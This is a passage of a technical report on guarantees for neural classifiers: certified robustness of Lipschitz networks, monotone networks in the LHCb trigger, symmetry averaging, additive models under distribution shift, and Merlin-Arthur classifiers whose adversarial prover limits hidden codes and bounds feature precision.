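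This also explains why earlier theorems that adversarial examples are unavoidable need not apply to photographs. Those theorems give strong conclusions only when the data are spread out enough. Pal and colleagues construct a concentrated distribution on a sphere for which the earlier bound is vacuous and a simple linear classifier is robust. Their evidence that real images are concentrated is indirect, inferred from people's ability to recognise images robustly. Nobody can measure from a sample the volume that all possible photographs of cats occupy.

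### Why training may not find it

Nobody can build Yang and colleagues' classifier from training examples alone. Pal and colleagues likewise note that their theorem gives no general way to construct the classifier. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that there may be no practical way to learn such a classifier.

In their example, every input has many coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label of +1 or −1 to each combination of them. One last coordinate equals that label times a small number. A classifier that reads only the sign of the last coordinate is easy to learn and always right, but an adversary can defeat it by setting that coordinate to zero. A classifier that applies the rule to the large coordinates is robust, because small perturbations can't flip their signs. But a learner has to discover the rule, and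 each training example gives the label for only one combination.

With a million training examples, their construction uses 26 large coordinates, which have about 67 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.5% of these, and on the rest no learner can do better than guessing, on average over all possible rules. Any learner's average robust accuracy is therefore below 51%. This is the oatmeal argument from the beginning of the report, except that here a learner can easily achieve high ordinary accuracy, but not high robust accuracy.

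The example is extreme because it averages over all rules, and real images surely follow more regular ones, but Prach and Lampert report a milder version of the same effect on digits and CIFAR photographs. More training data reliably improved robustness. Lipschitz networks could fit their training images robustly, so they were expressive enough, but they did much worse on new images. Some directions in the data contained almost none of its variation yet were enough to classify accurately, and an ordinary network can easily use these directions while a robust one cannot. Yang and colleagues also found large gaps between training and test performance in the robust methods they studied.

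More training data raises certified accuracy, but slowly. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 for each doubling of the training set. At that rate, another 15 points would require eight times as many images.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, tried larger networks instead. The networks use orthogonal matrices, shifts of the image by one position, and a unit that takes the absolute value of some of its inputs. None of these can increase the distance between two inputs. The table gives the best results, in per cent. For both CIFAR collections, they added artificially generated images to the training data.

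| Test images | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported | not reported |

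These were the highest certified accuracies in nearly all the comparisons with earlier Lipschitz networks, but the improvement was often modest relative to the increase in size. On CIFAR-10, a 2025 network with 68 million parameters had reached 78.3% at the smallest radius and 54.5% at the largest. On ImageNet, a network from the same work had reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters, although it used generated images, which the two-billion-parameter network did not. At a radius of 1, enough to change one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, a separately trained ImageNet model certified 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network in the comparison.

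Hu and colleagues also save computing time by approximating the orthogonal updates and using low-precision numbers. They restore exact orthogonality once per pass through the training data. Brau and colleagues caution that, with such shortcuts, the constant depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as in the final certificate.

### Outputs that can only rise

Sometimes a designer knows which way an output should respond to an input but not how strongly. A *monotone* network has that direction built in. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, start from a network g whose slope in each input lies between −λ and λ, and add λ times the sum of the inputs:

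f(x) = g(x) + λ(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

The slope of f in each input is the slope of g plus λ. Since the slope of g is at least −λ, the slope of f is at least 0, so raising one input while the others stay fixed never lowers f. The sum can leave out any input whose direction of effect is unknown.

The proof requires a limit on the slope in each input separately, so Kitouni and colleagues measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in the inputs, and scale down any weight-matrix column whose absolute values have too large a sum. They warn that the guarantee makes little sense when inputs cannot vary separately. If the second input is always the negative of the first, one falls whenever the other rises, so the output cannot rise with both.

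The method was designed for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that studies particles containing beauty or charm quarks. The collider's detectors produce more than 100 terabytes of data per second, far too much to store, so a system called a trigger decides in real time which collisions to keep. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023) emphasises that discarded collisions are lost for good.

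The particles LHCb looks for fly about a centimetre before they decay. A decay point far from the collision is therefore a promising sign, and a particle that lived longer than known physics predicts would be especially interesting. The training simulations cannot include every such particle, because nobody knows in advance what it would look like, but they include background events with very large displacements, such as those from particles hitting the detector material. In these simulations the largest displacements are more common for background than for the particles of interest, and an unconstrained network learned to reject events that had them.

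A monotone network cannot learn this because, all else being equal, a larger displacement never lowers its score. In the simulations of *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023), monotone models kept a nearly constant share of the wanted decays at all lifetimes above a few picoseconds, but they lost a few per cent of the wanted decays overall.

The condition comes from physics, but in the simulated events it fails at extreme displacements, where a larger displacement does not make a wanted decay more likely. The physicists impose it anyway because they judge a few surprising events to be worth more than a slightly higher average yield. The proof guarantees that the network obeys the condition, even for events unlike any in training, but it cannot show that the physicists' judgement is right.

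LHCb adopted the networks for its Run 3 data-taking period. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that they outperform the earlier decision trees and still run fast enough for the trigger. LHCb has also deployed Lipschitz networks to identify muons and electrons, although the results in *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (2026) come only from simulation.

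Run 3 also exposed a limit of the guarantee. Many measurements need the trigger to select long-lived particles equally well regardless of their lifetime. The network receives only quantities related to lifetime, such as how poorly a particle's track fits the collision point, and not the lifetime itself. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* that monotonicity in those quantities does not formally guarantee monotonicity in lifetime.

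The gap became important when the average number of visible collisions per crossing of the beams rose from 1.1 to 5.3. The software then more often combined tracks from different collisions into one false decay with a long apparent lifetime. Networks trained on such events can learn to give lower scores to decays with long lifetimes. In simulations of one well-understood decay, the share of events kept by the two-track selection fell by about 2.5 percentage points for each picosecond of lifetime beyond 4.

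Albrecht and colleagues added a training penalty for unwanted dependence on lifetime, which reduced the fall to about 1.1 points. For the three-track selection, the fall shrank from 2.2 points to 0.66 ± 0.55, which is almost compatible with no fall. The monotone structure stayed in place throughout, but the reduced dependence on lifetime that the physicists needed came from training, and they had to measure it.

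### Answers that ignore a symmetry

A designer may also know that some change to the input should not affect the answer. For example, mirroring a photograph does not change whether it shows a cat. The simplest way to impose this is to run the network on every transformed version of the input and average the outputs. The average is the same for all versions if the transformations form a complete set, like the four quarter-turns of a square.

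Averaging cannot raise the expected error if the transformed inputs occur as often as the originals and have the same labels, and if the error measure is *convex*. The first two are conditions on the world. Convexity is a condition on how we measure error, and it means that the error of an average is never more than the average of the errors. Squared error has this property.

The proof starts from convexity, which makes the error of the averaged output at most the average of the network's errors on the transformed versions. The conditions on the world make the network's expected error on any one kind of transformed version equal to its expected error on the originals. The averaged network's expected error is therefore no higher than the original network's.

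Suppose a network gives a cat photograph a score of 0.9 and its mirror image 0.5, when the correct score is 1 for both. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Averaging the two scores gives 0.7 for both images, with a squared error of 0.09.

The error rate is not convex, so the theorem does not cover it. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly at only one of its four quarter-turns and gives the same wrong class at the other three. A majority vote is then wrong at all four, which raises the error rate from 75% to 100% even though rotating the image does not change its correct class.

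Imposing a symmetry that doesn't hold does more damage. For example, a 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9. Suppose a network correctly gives every 6 a score of 1 and every 9 a score of 0. Averaging over the half-turn gives both digits 0.5, so the squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. Better training can't fix this, because the network must give the same output for a 6 and for the 9 it becomes when turned. Averaging over rotations of a few degrees would usually be harmless, and so would averaging over a half-turn if the only digits were 0 and 8.

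The two conditions can fail separately. An upside-down car is still a car, but upside-down cars are rare in photographs. A network trained on few of them may give them inaccurate scores, and averaging would then mix those scores into its outputs for ordinary photographs. People can check the condition on labels by looking at transformed examples, and a single 6 that becomes a 9 when rotated is enough to refute it. Checking the condition on frequencies requires knowing how the images arise.

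### Additive models and changing data

An *additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d).

An additive model of house prices might have one curve for floor area and another for age. Anyone can plot the curves and see how each input affects the predicted price, but the model cannot represent an interaction, such as age mattering more for large houses.

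Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) use this structure in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* to bound errors and simplify verification. Different sets of curves can give the same outputs, since we can add 10 to one curve and subtract 10 from another, so they first require each curve to average zero. They then prove that only one set of curves fits a given function, provided the curves must match it over inputs that vary independently.

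Real inputs often vary together. If two inputs are always equal in the data, a model that uses only the first and a model that uses only the second give the same outputs on every example, but their curves differ. Under the theorem, they count as different functions because they disagree on combinations of inputs that never occur. So the data alone still aren't enough to tell which curves are right.

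The benefit for verification is clearer, because each input can be checked separately. If each input may vary within its own interval, the largest possible output is c plus the sum of the curves' largest values on their intervals. One problem with d inputs therefore becomes d problems with one input each. If every curve is also monotone, evaluating it at the two ends of its interval is enough. This avoids the exponential number of cases that makes exact verification of ordinary networks slow.

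The main result concerns distribution shift. Gokavarapu and colleagues measure the shift by a distance ρ, the smallest average distance that the inputs would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. They assume *covariate shift*, meaning that different inputs may become more or less common but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. They also assume limits on how fast the predictor's output changes with its input, L_f, and how fast the error measure changes with that output, L_ℓ. Their bound is

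error after the shift ≤ error before the shift + ρ·L_ℓ·L_f.

This bound is false as stated. The sensor from the nearest-neighbour example, which reads at most 0.4 for intact parts and at least 0.6 for cracked parts, gives a counterexample. If 90% of parts read 0.4 and 10% read 0.6, and these shares are later reversed, the label for each reading stays the same, so this is covariate shift, and ρ is only 0.16. A predictor that always answers "intact" has L_f = 0, so the bound implies that its error cannot increase, but its error rises from 10% to 90%.

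The proof wrongly uses the same label probabilities when it compares the expected error at two different inputs. The bound holds if every input keeps its label as it moves and ρ is the average distance moved, as when a sensor drifts and reads slightly higher for every part. Class separation can ensure that inputs keep their labels if every input moves less than the gap between the classes. Limiting the average movement is not enough, because a few inputs may still move farther than that.

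The version for additive models has the same gap and is also looser than necessary. It replaces L_f with the sum of the curves' steepest slopes, but the largest of those slopes is enough when distance is the sum of the changes in each input. For ten equally steep curves, the extra term is therefore ten times larger than it needs to be.

Gokavarapu and colleagues illustrate their results with worked examples rather than experiments on real data. One example, for a straight-line predictor with a single input, computes ρ exactly by sorting the old readings and a set of new, unlabelled ones, then adds ρ times the slope of the line to the old error. The example carries each old label along with its reading, an assumption missing from the general bound.

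## The Merlin-Arthur classifier and its theorem

The structures covered so far constrain the function that a network computes. A designer can instead constrain how a classifier reaches its answer by splitting it into two networks. The first, the selector, receives the whole input and picks out a feature, which is a small part of the input such as a few words of a review or a patch of a photograph. The second predicts the class from the feature alone, so the feature ought to explain the answer.

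### How accuracy can hide a code

Suppose the task is to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and every photograph shows both sea and sky. If training rewards the two networks only for accuracy, they can learn a code in which the selector sends a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and the second network classifies the photograph by which patch it receives.

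According to Turan (2023), in *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, a patch of sea sent by the selector indicates a boat with probability 1. In the original photographs, sea indicates a boat with probability 0.5, because it is equally common in both classes. The answers are always right, but the explanation "boat, because of the sea" is worthless, since the selector has already classified the photograph and uses the sea only to pass on the result.

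The same thing can happen with text. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give the example of a selector that picks a comma from every text in one class and a full stop from every text in the other. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) found signs of such codes in practice. They trained an existing selector-classifier pair to judge beer reviews from very short extracts, and the selector tended to pick colour words such as "yellow". Most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, whether or not the reviewer liked it. This only hints at a code, since some colours may be more popular than others, and accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is right.

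### An adversary that exploits the code

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) adds a third player to remove the advantage of such codes. The names Merlin and Arthur come from a protocol in complexity theory. Merlin, a prover with unlimited computing power, sends a proof to Arthur, a verifier with limited computing power who does not trust him. A good protocol is complete, meaning that Merlin can convince Arthur of true statements, and sound, meaning that any prover has at most a small probability of convincing Arthur of a false one.

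In the classifier, the network Arthur names the class. Merlin selects a feature of the input to lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana selects one to lead Arthur to a wrong class. Arthur gets no indication of who sent a feature, and may answer "Don't know". Training always rewards Arthur for the correct class, but rewards "Don't know" only when the feature came from Morgana.

The code between Merlin and Arthur then breaks down in four steps:

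1. Morgana sends a patch of sky from a photograph of a boat, and Arthur answers "island".
2. Training penalises these mistakes, so Arthur starts to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky.
3. Arthur cannot tell Merlin's patches from Morgana's, so Merlin can no longer get a correct answer with sea or sky either.
4. Training pushes Merlin towards features that occur in only one class, such as a hull. Morgana can send only what is in the photograph, and a photograph of an island without boats contains no hull.

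These steps describe the incentives, but nothing guarantees that three networks trained against each other will settle on informative features. The approach is to train the networks and then measure on test data how well Merlin and Morgana each succeed. This avoids having to solve the hard problem of finding small sufficient reasons.

Arthur also has to judge each feature by itself, whereas the judge in a debate sees the evidence from both sides together. Wäldchen and colleagues show that a code can still work in that setting. In their example, each input is a pair of neighbouring whole numbers. In one class the second number is larger, as in (3, 4) and (5, 6), and in the other it is smaller, as in (3, 2) and (5, 4). Except at the ends of the list, each number occurs in a given position once in each class, so a single number gives no information about the class.

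Merlin can nevertheless agree to send the smaller number, so Arthur can assume the missing one is larger by 1. If Morgana sends the larger number, a judge who sees both features knows the whole pair and answers correctly. But if Arthur sees only one feature at a time, Morgana can send the 4 from (3, 4), and Arthur will wrongly conclude that the pair is (5, 4).

### Earlier games and what they assumed

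Chang and colleagues had already added an adversary in 2019. In their game, one selector picks words from positive reviews and another, the adversary, picks words from negative ones. Both try to convince a discriminator that their words came from a positive review. The adversary's best strategy is to copy the helpful selector as far as the negative reviews allow. If "superb" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, the adversary can send it for at most 2% of its reviews. It can copy commas almost perfectly, so the helpful selector gains nothing by sending them.

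Chang and colleagues proved that the helpful selector does best by choosing words that carry a lot of information about its class. But their proof treats a review as a collection of words that occur independently of each other within each class, and assumes that the selectors choose each word without regard to the others, although "good" means something different after "not". The proof also assumes optimal players and gives no figure for how informative the words are when the players aren't optimal.

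Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, studied when a game between provers and a verifier settles on perfect completeness and soundness. According to Wäldchen and colleagues, this analysis assumes that a perfect strategy exists and that training can reach it. When features are small, a perfect strategy often doesn't exist. For example, a few pixels may be enough to tell most 4s from most 9s, but not all.

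Wäldchen and colleagues drop all these assumptions. Their features may depend on each other, their selectors may use the whole input, and no player has to be optimal. Dropping the assumptions adds two quantities to their bound, one describing the data and the other describing how good Morgana is compared with Merlin. They believe theirs is the first numerical lower bound on how informative the features in such a game are.

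### Precision and information

The precision of a feature is the probability that an input containing it has the same class as the input it was taken from. If Merlin takes a feature z from an input y, and c(x) is the true class of an input x, then

precision = P( c(x) = c(y), given that x contains z ).

In the boat example, a patch of sea has a precision of 0.5 and a hull may have a precision close to 1. Merlin's average precision is the precision of the feature he sends for each input, averaged over all inputs.

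Precision resembles δ-relevance, but it uses the ground truth instead of the network's output, and real inputs instead of random fillings. It is useful only for small features, since a whole photograph that occurs once always has a precision of 1.

We can also express how informative a feature is in bits. If both classes are equally common, somebody who has not seen the input lacks one bit of information about its class. Learning that the input contains a feature of precision p reduces this uncertainty to

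H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A precision of 0.5 leaves the full bit of uncertainty, 0.9 leaves 0.47 bits and 1 leaves none. Wäldchen and colleagues call the reduction in uncertainty the *mutual information* between the feature and the class. They prove that its average over Merlin's features is at least the initial uncertainty minus H_b of the average precision.

This differs from ordinary mutual information, which also averages over inputs that lack the feature. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025), which moves the game from pixels to more abstract concepts, restates the bound for the ordinary mutual information between the class and whether an input contains the feature. That version is false. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, half in each class, and each has a feature that occurs in no other input. Finding one of these features determines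 the class, so it provides one bit. The ordinary mutual information is only about 0.001 bits, because the other 999 inputs lack the feature.

Measuring the precision directly is difficult because it requires other inputs that contain exactly the same feature, and a feature large enough to indicate the class may occur only once in the whole dataset. Researchers have tried to get around this by having a model of the data fill in the rest of the image, but a bad model gives misleading results. For example, if the model surrounds a cat-shaped piece of a black image with random noise, the result shows a cat that was not in the original. Given a ship, a model trained on photographs fills in the water that usually surrounds ships, which hides the fault in a classifier that recognises only water.

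The theorems below avoid the need for such a model by using two error rates. The completeness error ε_c is the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to give the correct class when shown Merlin's feature. The soundness error ε_s is the share for which Arthur gives the wrong class when shown Morgana's. Each rate is calculated separately for each class, and the higher value is used. Otherwise, an Arthur that always answered "boat" could look good on a collection of mostly boats. An Arthur that always answers "Don't know" has a soundness error of 0 and a completeness error of 1.

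### A guarantee with a perfect adversary

The first theorem assumes a perfect Morgana, who finds a misleading feature whenever an input contains one. Arthur fails on an input if Merlin's feature does not lead him to the correct class or if Morgana can find one that leads him to the wrong class. Let ε_M be the share of inputs on which the best possible Arthur fails. The theorem is that we can remove a share ε_M of the inputs so that, among those that remain, every feature Merlin sends has a precision of 1.

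To prove this, we remove the inputs on which Arthur fails. Suppose a boat photograph and an island photograph both remain, and the island photograph contains the feature Merlin sends for the boat. Arthur must answer "boat" to this feature, since otherwise we would have removed the boat photograph. But then Morgana could send the same feature from the island photograph and Arthur would again answer "boat", so we would have removed the island photograph. This contradicts our assumption, so no feature that Merlin sends for a remaining input occurs in a remaining input of the other class.

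The argument works for any Arthur, so nobody has to find the best one. But it does need the perfect Morgana, and it says nothing about precision over the full set of inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues show with a small artificial dataset of fish and fruit that this precision can be poor:

| Class | Images with one item | Crowded image |
|---|---|---|
| A | six, each with a different fish | one with all six fruits |
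| B | six, each with a different fruit | one with all six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers A to any fish and B to any fruit. This fails on only 2 of the 14 images, the crowded ones. The image with all six fruits belongs to class A but contains no fish for Merlin to send, and any of its fruits leads Arthur to answer B. The image with all six fish fails in the same way.

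However, each individual fish occurs in exactly one image of class A and one of class B, and so does each fruit. So every feature Merlin sends has a precision of 0.5 and provides no information about the class. If we remove the two crowded images, as the theorem allows, each feature determines the class.

Larger versions of the example are worse, because the errors shrink while the precision stays at 0.5. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, the completeness and soundness errors are both only 1%. High completeness and soundness, even against a perfect adversary, therefore do not guarantee informative features.

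Another remedy also fails on this dataset. Yu, Chang and colleagues proposed giving a second classifier the part of the input that the selector leaves out, and training the selector so that this classifier does no better than chance. When the selector takes the only fish from an image, the second classifier has nothing left to use, so it can recognise the class only in the two crowded images.

### Features bunched in a few inputs

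The six fish are spread over six images in class A but all appear in a single image in class B. That image makes every fish uninformative about the class, but it is the only one where Morgana can use them to fool Arthur. Wäldchen and colleagues measure this imbalance with the *asymmetric feature correlation*, κ.

To compute κ, take a set F of features, such as all the fish, and one of the classes, such as A. Consider only the images that contain something from F. For a single feature z in F, divide

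- the share of these images in the *other* class that contain z

by

- the share of these images in the *chosen* class that contain z.

In the example, class B has one image with fish, and it contains every fish, so the first share is 1. Class A has six images with fish, and each fish occurs in one of them, so the second share is 1/6. The ratio is 6. In general, the ratio may vary between features, so we take the largest ratio among the features in each image of the chosen class and average over those images. Then κ is the largest such average over all choices of F and class, which is 6 here.

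If F contains a single feature that occurs in both classes, both shares are 1, so κ is normally at least 1. It is close to 1 only if no set of features is much more bunched in one class than in the other. A more realistic example of a large κ might be a collection of emails in which many legitimate messages each mention one product from a shop, while a single spam message lists the entire catalogue.

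Nobody knows how to calculate κ for a complex dataset, since that would mean searching through all sets of features in all possible inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the largest number of features that any one input contains. This bound depends on what counts as a feature. A 28-by-28-pixel image contains 576 patches of five by five pixels. If Merlin may choose any ten pixels instead, the image contains more than 10²² features.

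Values of this size are possible in principle. Suppose one class contains a single all-red image, and the other contains every image in which exactly half the pixels are red. The all-red image contains the red pixels of every image in the second class. With 100 pixels, there are about 10²⁹ such sets of red pixels, and κ is equally large.

### An adversary that can miss

A perfect Morgana is realistic only when there are few features to try. For census records with 14 attributes, for instance, there are 3,432 ways to choose seven, and a computer can quickly try them all. For images, Morgana has to be another trained network or a non-exhaustive search, and either may miss features that would have misled Arthur.

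The second theorem therefore asks less of Morgana, who only needs to find features that Merlin also uses, and only about as often as Merlin finds them. The *relative success rate* α measures this. For the answer "boat", consider all the features that Merlin takes from boat photographs and that lead Arthur to answer "boat". Then divide

- how often Morgana gets the answer "boat" from island photographs that contain such a feature

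by

- how often Merlin gets the answer "boat" from boat photographs that contain such a feature.

The value of α is the smaller of this ratio and the corresponding one for "island". If α is 1/2 and Merlin always succeeds, Morgana may miss half the opportunities. The share of island photographs that contain one of Merlin's features could then be twice the share on which Morgana succeeds. To allow for this, the theorem divides the soundness error by α.

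Even a crude Morgana gives a lower limit on α. If an input contains K features and Morgana tries n different ones at random, the chance of hitting a particular one is n/K, so α is at least n/K. Wäldchen and colleagues print this fraction inverted, as K/n. Trying 100 of the 576 patches in a small image guarantees only that α is at least about 0.17.

The value of α can also be close to zero, because a feature may be much harder to find in one class than in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues construct an example from images with numerical pixel values. In class A, every image has exactly k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number s. For each of these images, class B contains an image that has the same k values among many others.

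Merlin sends all k non-zero pixels for class A, and any k + 1 non-zero pixels for class B. Arthur answers A if it receives k pixels that add up to s, B if it receives k + 1 pixels, and "Don't know" otherwise. Merlin's pixels for class A also occur in class B, so they are uninformative. But to exploit this, Morgana would have to find k pixels that add up to s in an image with many non-zero pixels. This is a version of the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so a Morgana with limited computing time would usually fail and Arthur would look sound.

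Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, for example in hiring. Auditors would test the employer's Arthur with their own Morgana. The researchers point out that this works only if the auditors' Morgana has as much computational power as the employer's Merlin.

### The bound

With these definitions, the second theorem gives a lower bound on Merlin's average precision over the whole distribution of inputs:

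precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − κα⁻¹ε_s / (1 − ε_c + κα⁻¹B⁻¹ε_s).

| Symbol | Meaning | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ε_c | how often Arthur fails to give the correct class from Merlin's feature, in the worse class | labelled test data |
| ε_s | how often Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong class, in the worse class | labelled test data and a particular Morgana |
| B | how many times more common the larger class is than the smaller | frequencies of the labels |
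| κ | how far features can be spread out in one class and bunched in the other | assumption |
| α | how often Morgana exploits Merlin's features, relative to Merlin | assumption, unless Morgana tries every feature |

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose boats and islands are equally common, so B = 1, and ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.02, α = 1 and κ = 2. Merlin gets the answer "boat" for at least 95% of boat photographs, so at least 95% of them contain one of his successful boat features. At most 2% of island photographs contain one, because Morgana could use it to fool Arthur. As a group, these features are therefore at least 47 times as common among boats as among islands.

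Individual features may do worse than the group, as the fish did, but κ limits how much worse they can be on average. With κ = 2, a feature is on average at most 2 × 0.02 / 0.95, or about 0.042, times as common among islands as among boats. The average precision is therefore at least 1/1.042, or about 0.96. The proof then subtracts the 5% of boats for which Merlin may fail, as if the features sent for them had a precision of 0, which leaves about 0.91. The same calculation applies to islands.

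An average precision of 0.91 means the features provide at least 1 − H_b(0.91) ≈ 0.56 bits of the one bit needed to determine the class. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as κ grows or α shrinks, with the other values unchanged; κ and α affect it only through the ratio κ/α.

| κ/α | Average precision at least | Information at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.56 bits |
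| 5 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.07 bits |
| 50 | 0.44 | none |

With two equally common classes, an uninformative feature has a precision of 0.5, so a lower bound of 0.44 doesn't guarantee any information. We should not put this bound into the formula for H_b. Under that formula, a precision of 0.1 is as informative as 0.9, which is right for a known precision but not for a lower bound.

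The fish-and-fruit dataset shows that the bound has little room for improvement. With n fish and n fruits, κ is n, both errors are 1/(n + 1), and α and B are 1. The bound is then 1/2 − 1/(n + 1), while the true precision is 1/2. For n = 6 the bound is 0.36, and for n = 99 it is 0.49. A better general bound would need more information about the data or the players.

The guarantee applies to average precision over inputs, so individual features may be much less precise. With an average precision of 0.91, up to 45% of inputs could have features with precision below 0.8, or 90% of the features could have precision just below 0.9.

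Unequal classes weaken the guarantee further. If 90% of the photographs show boats, an uninformative feature has an average precision of 0.82, because most pairs of photographs belong to the same class. The initial uncertainty about the class is only 0.47 bits. With the same errors as before and κ = 2, the bound on precision is still about 0.91, but it now guarantees less than 0.03 bits of information about the class.

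This matters when there are more than two classes, which the original theorem doesn't cover. Turan and colleagues apply it to one class at a time, with all the other classes combined into a second class. If there are 1,000 equally common classes, the combined class is 999 times as common as the single one, and the theorem guarantees some information only if the bound on precision exceeds 0.999. The completeness error for each class would have to be below 0.1%. They give class imbalance as one reason for not calculating the bound in their experiments. They use the theorem to motivate their method and do not claim to have certified anything with it.

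### What test data can and cannot supply

Anyone with labelled test data can estimate ε_c, ε_s and B. This is an advantage over asking whether a feature is informative, which often requires a trustworthy model of the data. But the estimates have a margin of error, for which Wäldchen and colleagues give a standard formula. With 1,000 test inputs in each class, we have to add about 0.047 to both estimated errors to be 95% confident that the true values are no higher. In the example with κ = 2, this lowers the guaranteed precision from 0.91 to 0.77. With 10,000 test inputs in each class, the guaranteed precision is 0.87.

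Wäldchen and colleagues allow for distribution shift by adding to both errors a term that measures how far the test distribution is from the true one. This term is unknown without independent information about the true distribution.

Completeness measures ordinary accuracy only if Merlin selects features without access to the true label. The theorem allows Merlin to be any rule that picks a feature from an input, including one that uses the label. Such a Merlin can show that Arthur responds correctly to good features, but it cannot be used on new inputs, whose labels are unknown.

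Turan and colleagues acknowledge that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data. We could use the number of features per input in place of κ, but the soundness error would then have to be very small. With 576 patches per image, α = B = 1 and a completeness error of 0.05, a precision of 0.9 requires a soundness error of less than 0.00009. To establish this with 95% confidence, we would need about 35,000 test images in each class, and Morgana would have to fail on all of them.

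Wäldchen and colleagues instead assume that both κ and α are "O(1)", computer science notation for quantities that stay within constant limits as a problem grows. This is reasonable for a general theory, but it doesn't help with any particular dataset, because 2 and 50 are both constants. They acknowledge that they cannot currently confirm that a dataset has a small κ, but they conjecture that Merlin would find it computationally hard to exploit a large κ. The next section discusses this conjecture.

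For α, Turan and colleagues give Merlin and Morgana the same network architecture and treat this as informal evidence that the two are about equally strong. It is not proof, because in the subset sum example Merlin would have an easy task and Morgana a hard one even if the two were identical.

The theorem also requires every input to have exactly one correct class. When the same input can belong to either class, as in the earlier example of guessing a person's sex from height, even the whole input has a precision below 1.

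### Informative features need not be causes

A feature can be highly informative about a class for reasons unrelated to what defines it. Suppose that in some collection of photographs, most of the horses come from one agency, which prints its name in the corner. Merlin can send the agency's name as evidence of a horse, and Morgana can't find it in photographs of anything else. Completeness, soundness and precision are all high, and the theorem holds, even though the name has nothing to do with what makes an animal a horse.

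The adversary therefore removes only the codes that Merlin and Arthur invent. In the boat example, sea was equally common in both classes, so only Merlin's choices linked it to boats. The link between horses and the agency's name exists in the data, so the adversary does not remove it. Turan and colleagues state that their guarantee is not causal, and Wäldchen and colleagues warn that informative features may rest on spurious correlations.

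If the link holds only in the test data, the theorem can still help to expose it. Wäldchen and colleagues prove, almost directly from the definitions, that a feature's precision in the world is at least its precision in the test data minus the difference between the two distributions for that feature. If Merlin keeps sending patches of water as evidence of boats, and the bound guarantees that the features are precise, then either water indicates boats among the inputs the classifier will receive, or the test data has too few photographs of water without boats. Somebody who knows where the photographs came from has to decide which it is.

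## Merlin-Arthur classifiers in experiments, and how hard they are to cheat

The bound on precision depends on κ and α, which nobody can compute for realistic data. Wäldchen and colleagues tested what trained provers do when cheating is rewarded, and compared the bound with precision where precision can be measured.

### A classifier that has to hide its reason

For the first test, they used census records with 14 attributes, such as education and weekly working hours. They removed "relationship" and "marital status", which correlate strongly with sex, and trained a deliberately discriminatory classifier to accept only men. Merlin and Morgana could each send Arthur one attribute. Training also penalised Merlin, with strength β, for sending "sex", which pushed him to convey the decision without revealing that it was based on sex.

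Another parameter, γ, determined how heavily training penalised Arthur when Morgana fooled him. Training ignored soundness when γ was 0, and raising γ to 0.67 produced a soundness of at least 90%.

| γ | β | What Merlin sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | sex | open discrimination |
| 0 | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | hidden discrimination, but Morgana can fool Arthur |
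| 0.67 | 3.5 | sex, despite the penalty | open discrimination |
| 0.67 | 10 | other attributes | accuracy falls to 0.45 |

The second row shows the same code as the boat example. Every record contains both an education entry and a working-hours entry, so Arthur learns the person's sex from which one Merlin sends. Morgana can exploit this by sending a woman's education entry, which makes Arthur accept her. Once training penalises such mistakes, Merlin must either reveal the attribute itself or lose accuracy.

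Wäldchen and colleagues describe an accuracy of 0.45 as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination stops. They are probably right, but the figure alone doesn't prove it, because Arthur can also answer "Don't know". An Arthur that classified 45% of people correctly and abstained on the rest would have the same accuracy without guessing.

The evidence that Merlin could not hide the discrimination comes from how the trained networks behaved, because the theorem gives no useful guarantee here. With one attribute per message and 12 attributes per record, we know only that κ is at most 12. With a soundness error of 10%, the theorem's lower bound on precision is then below 0.5, even if completeness is perfect.

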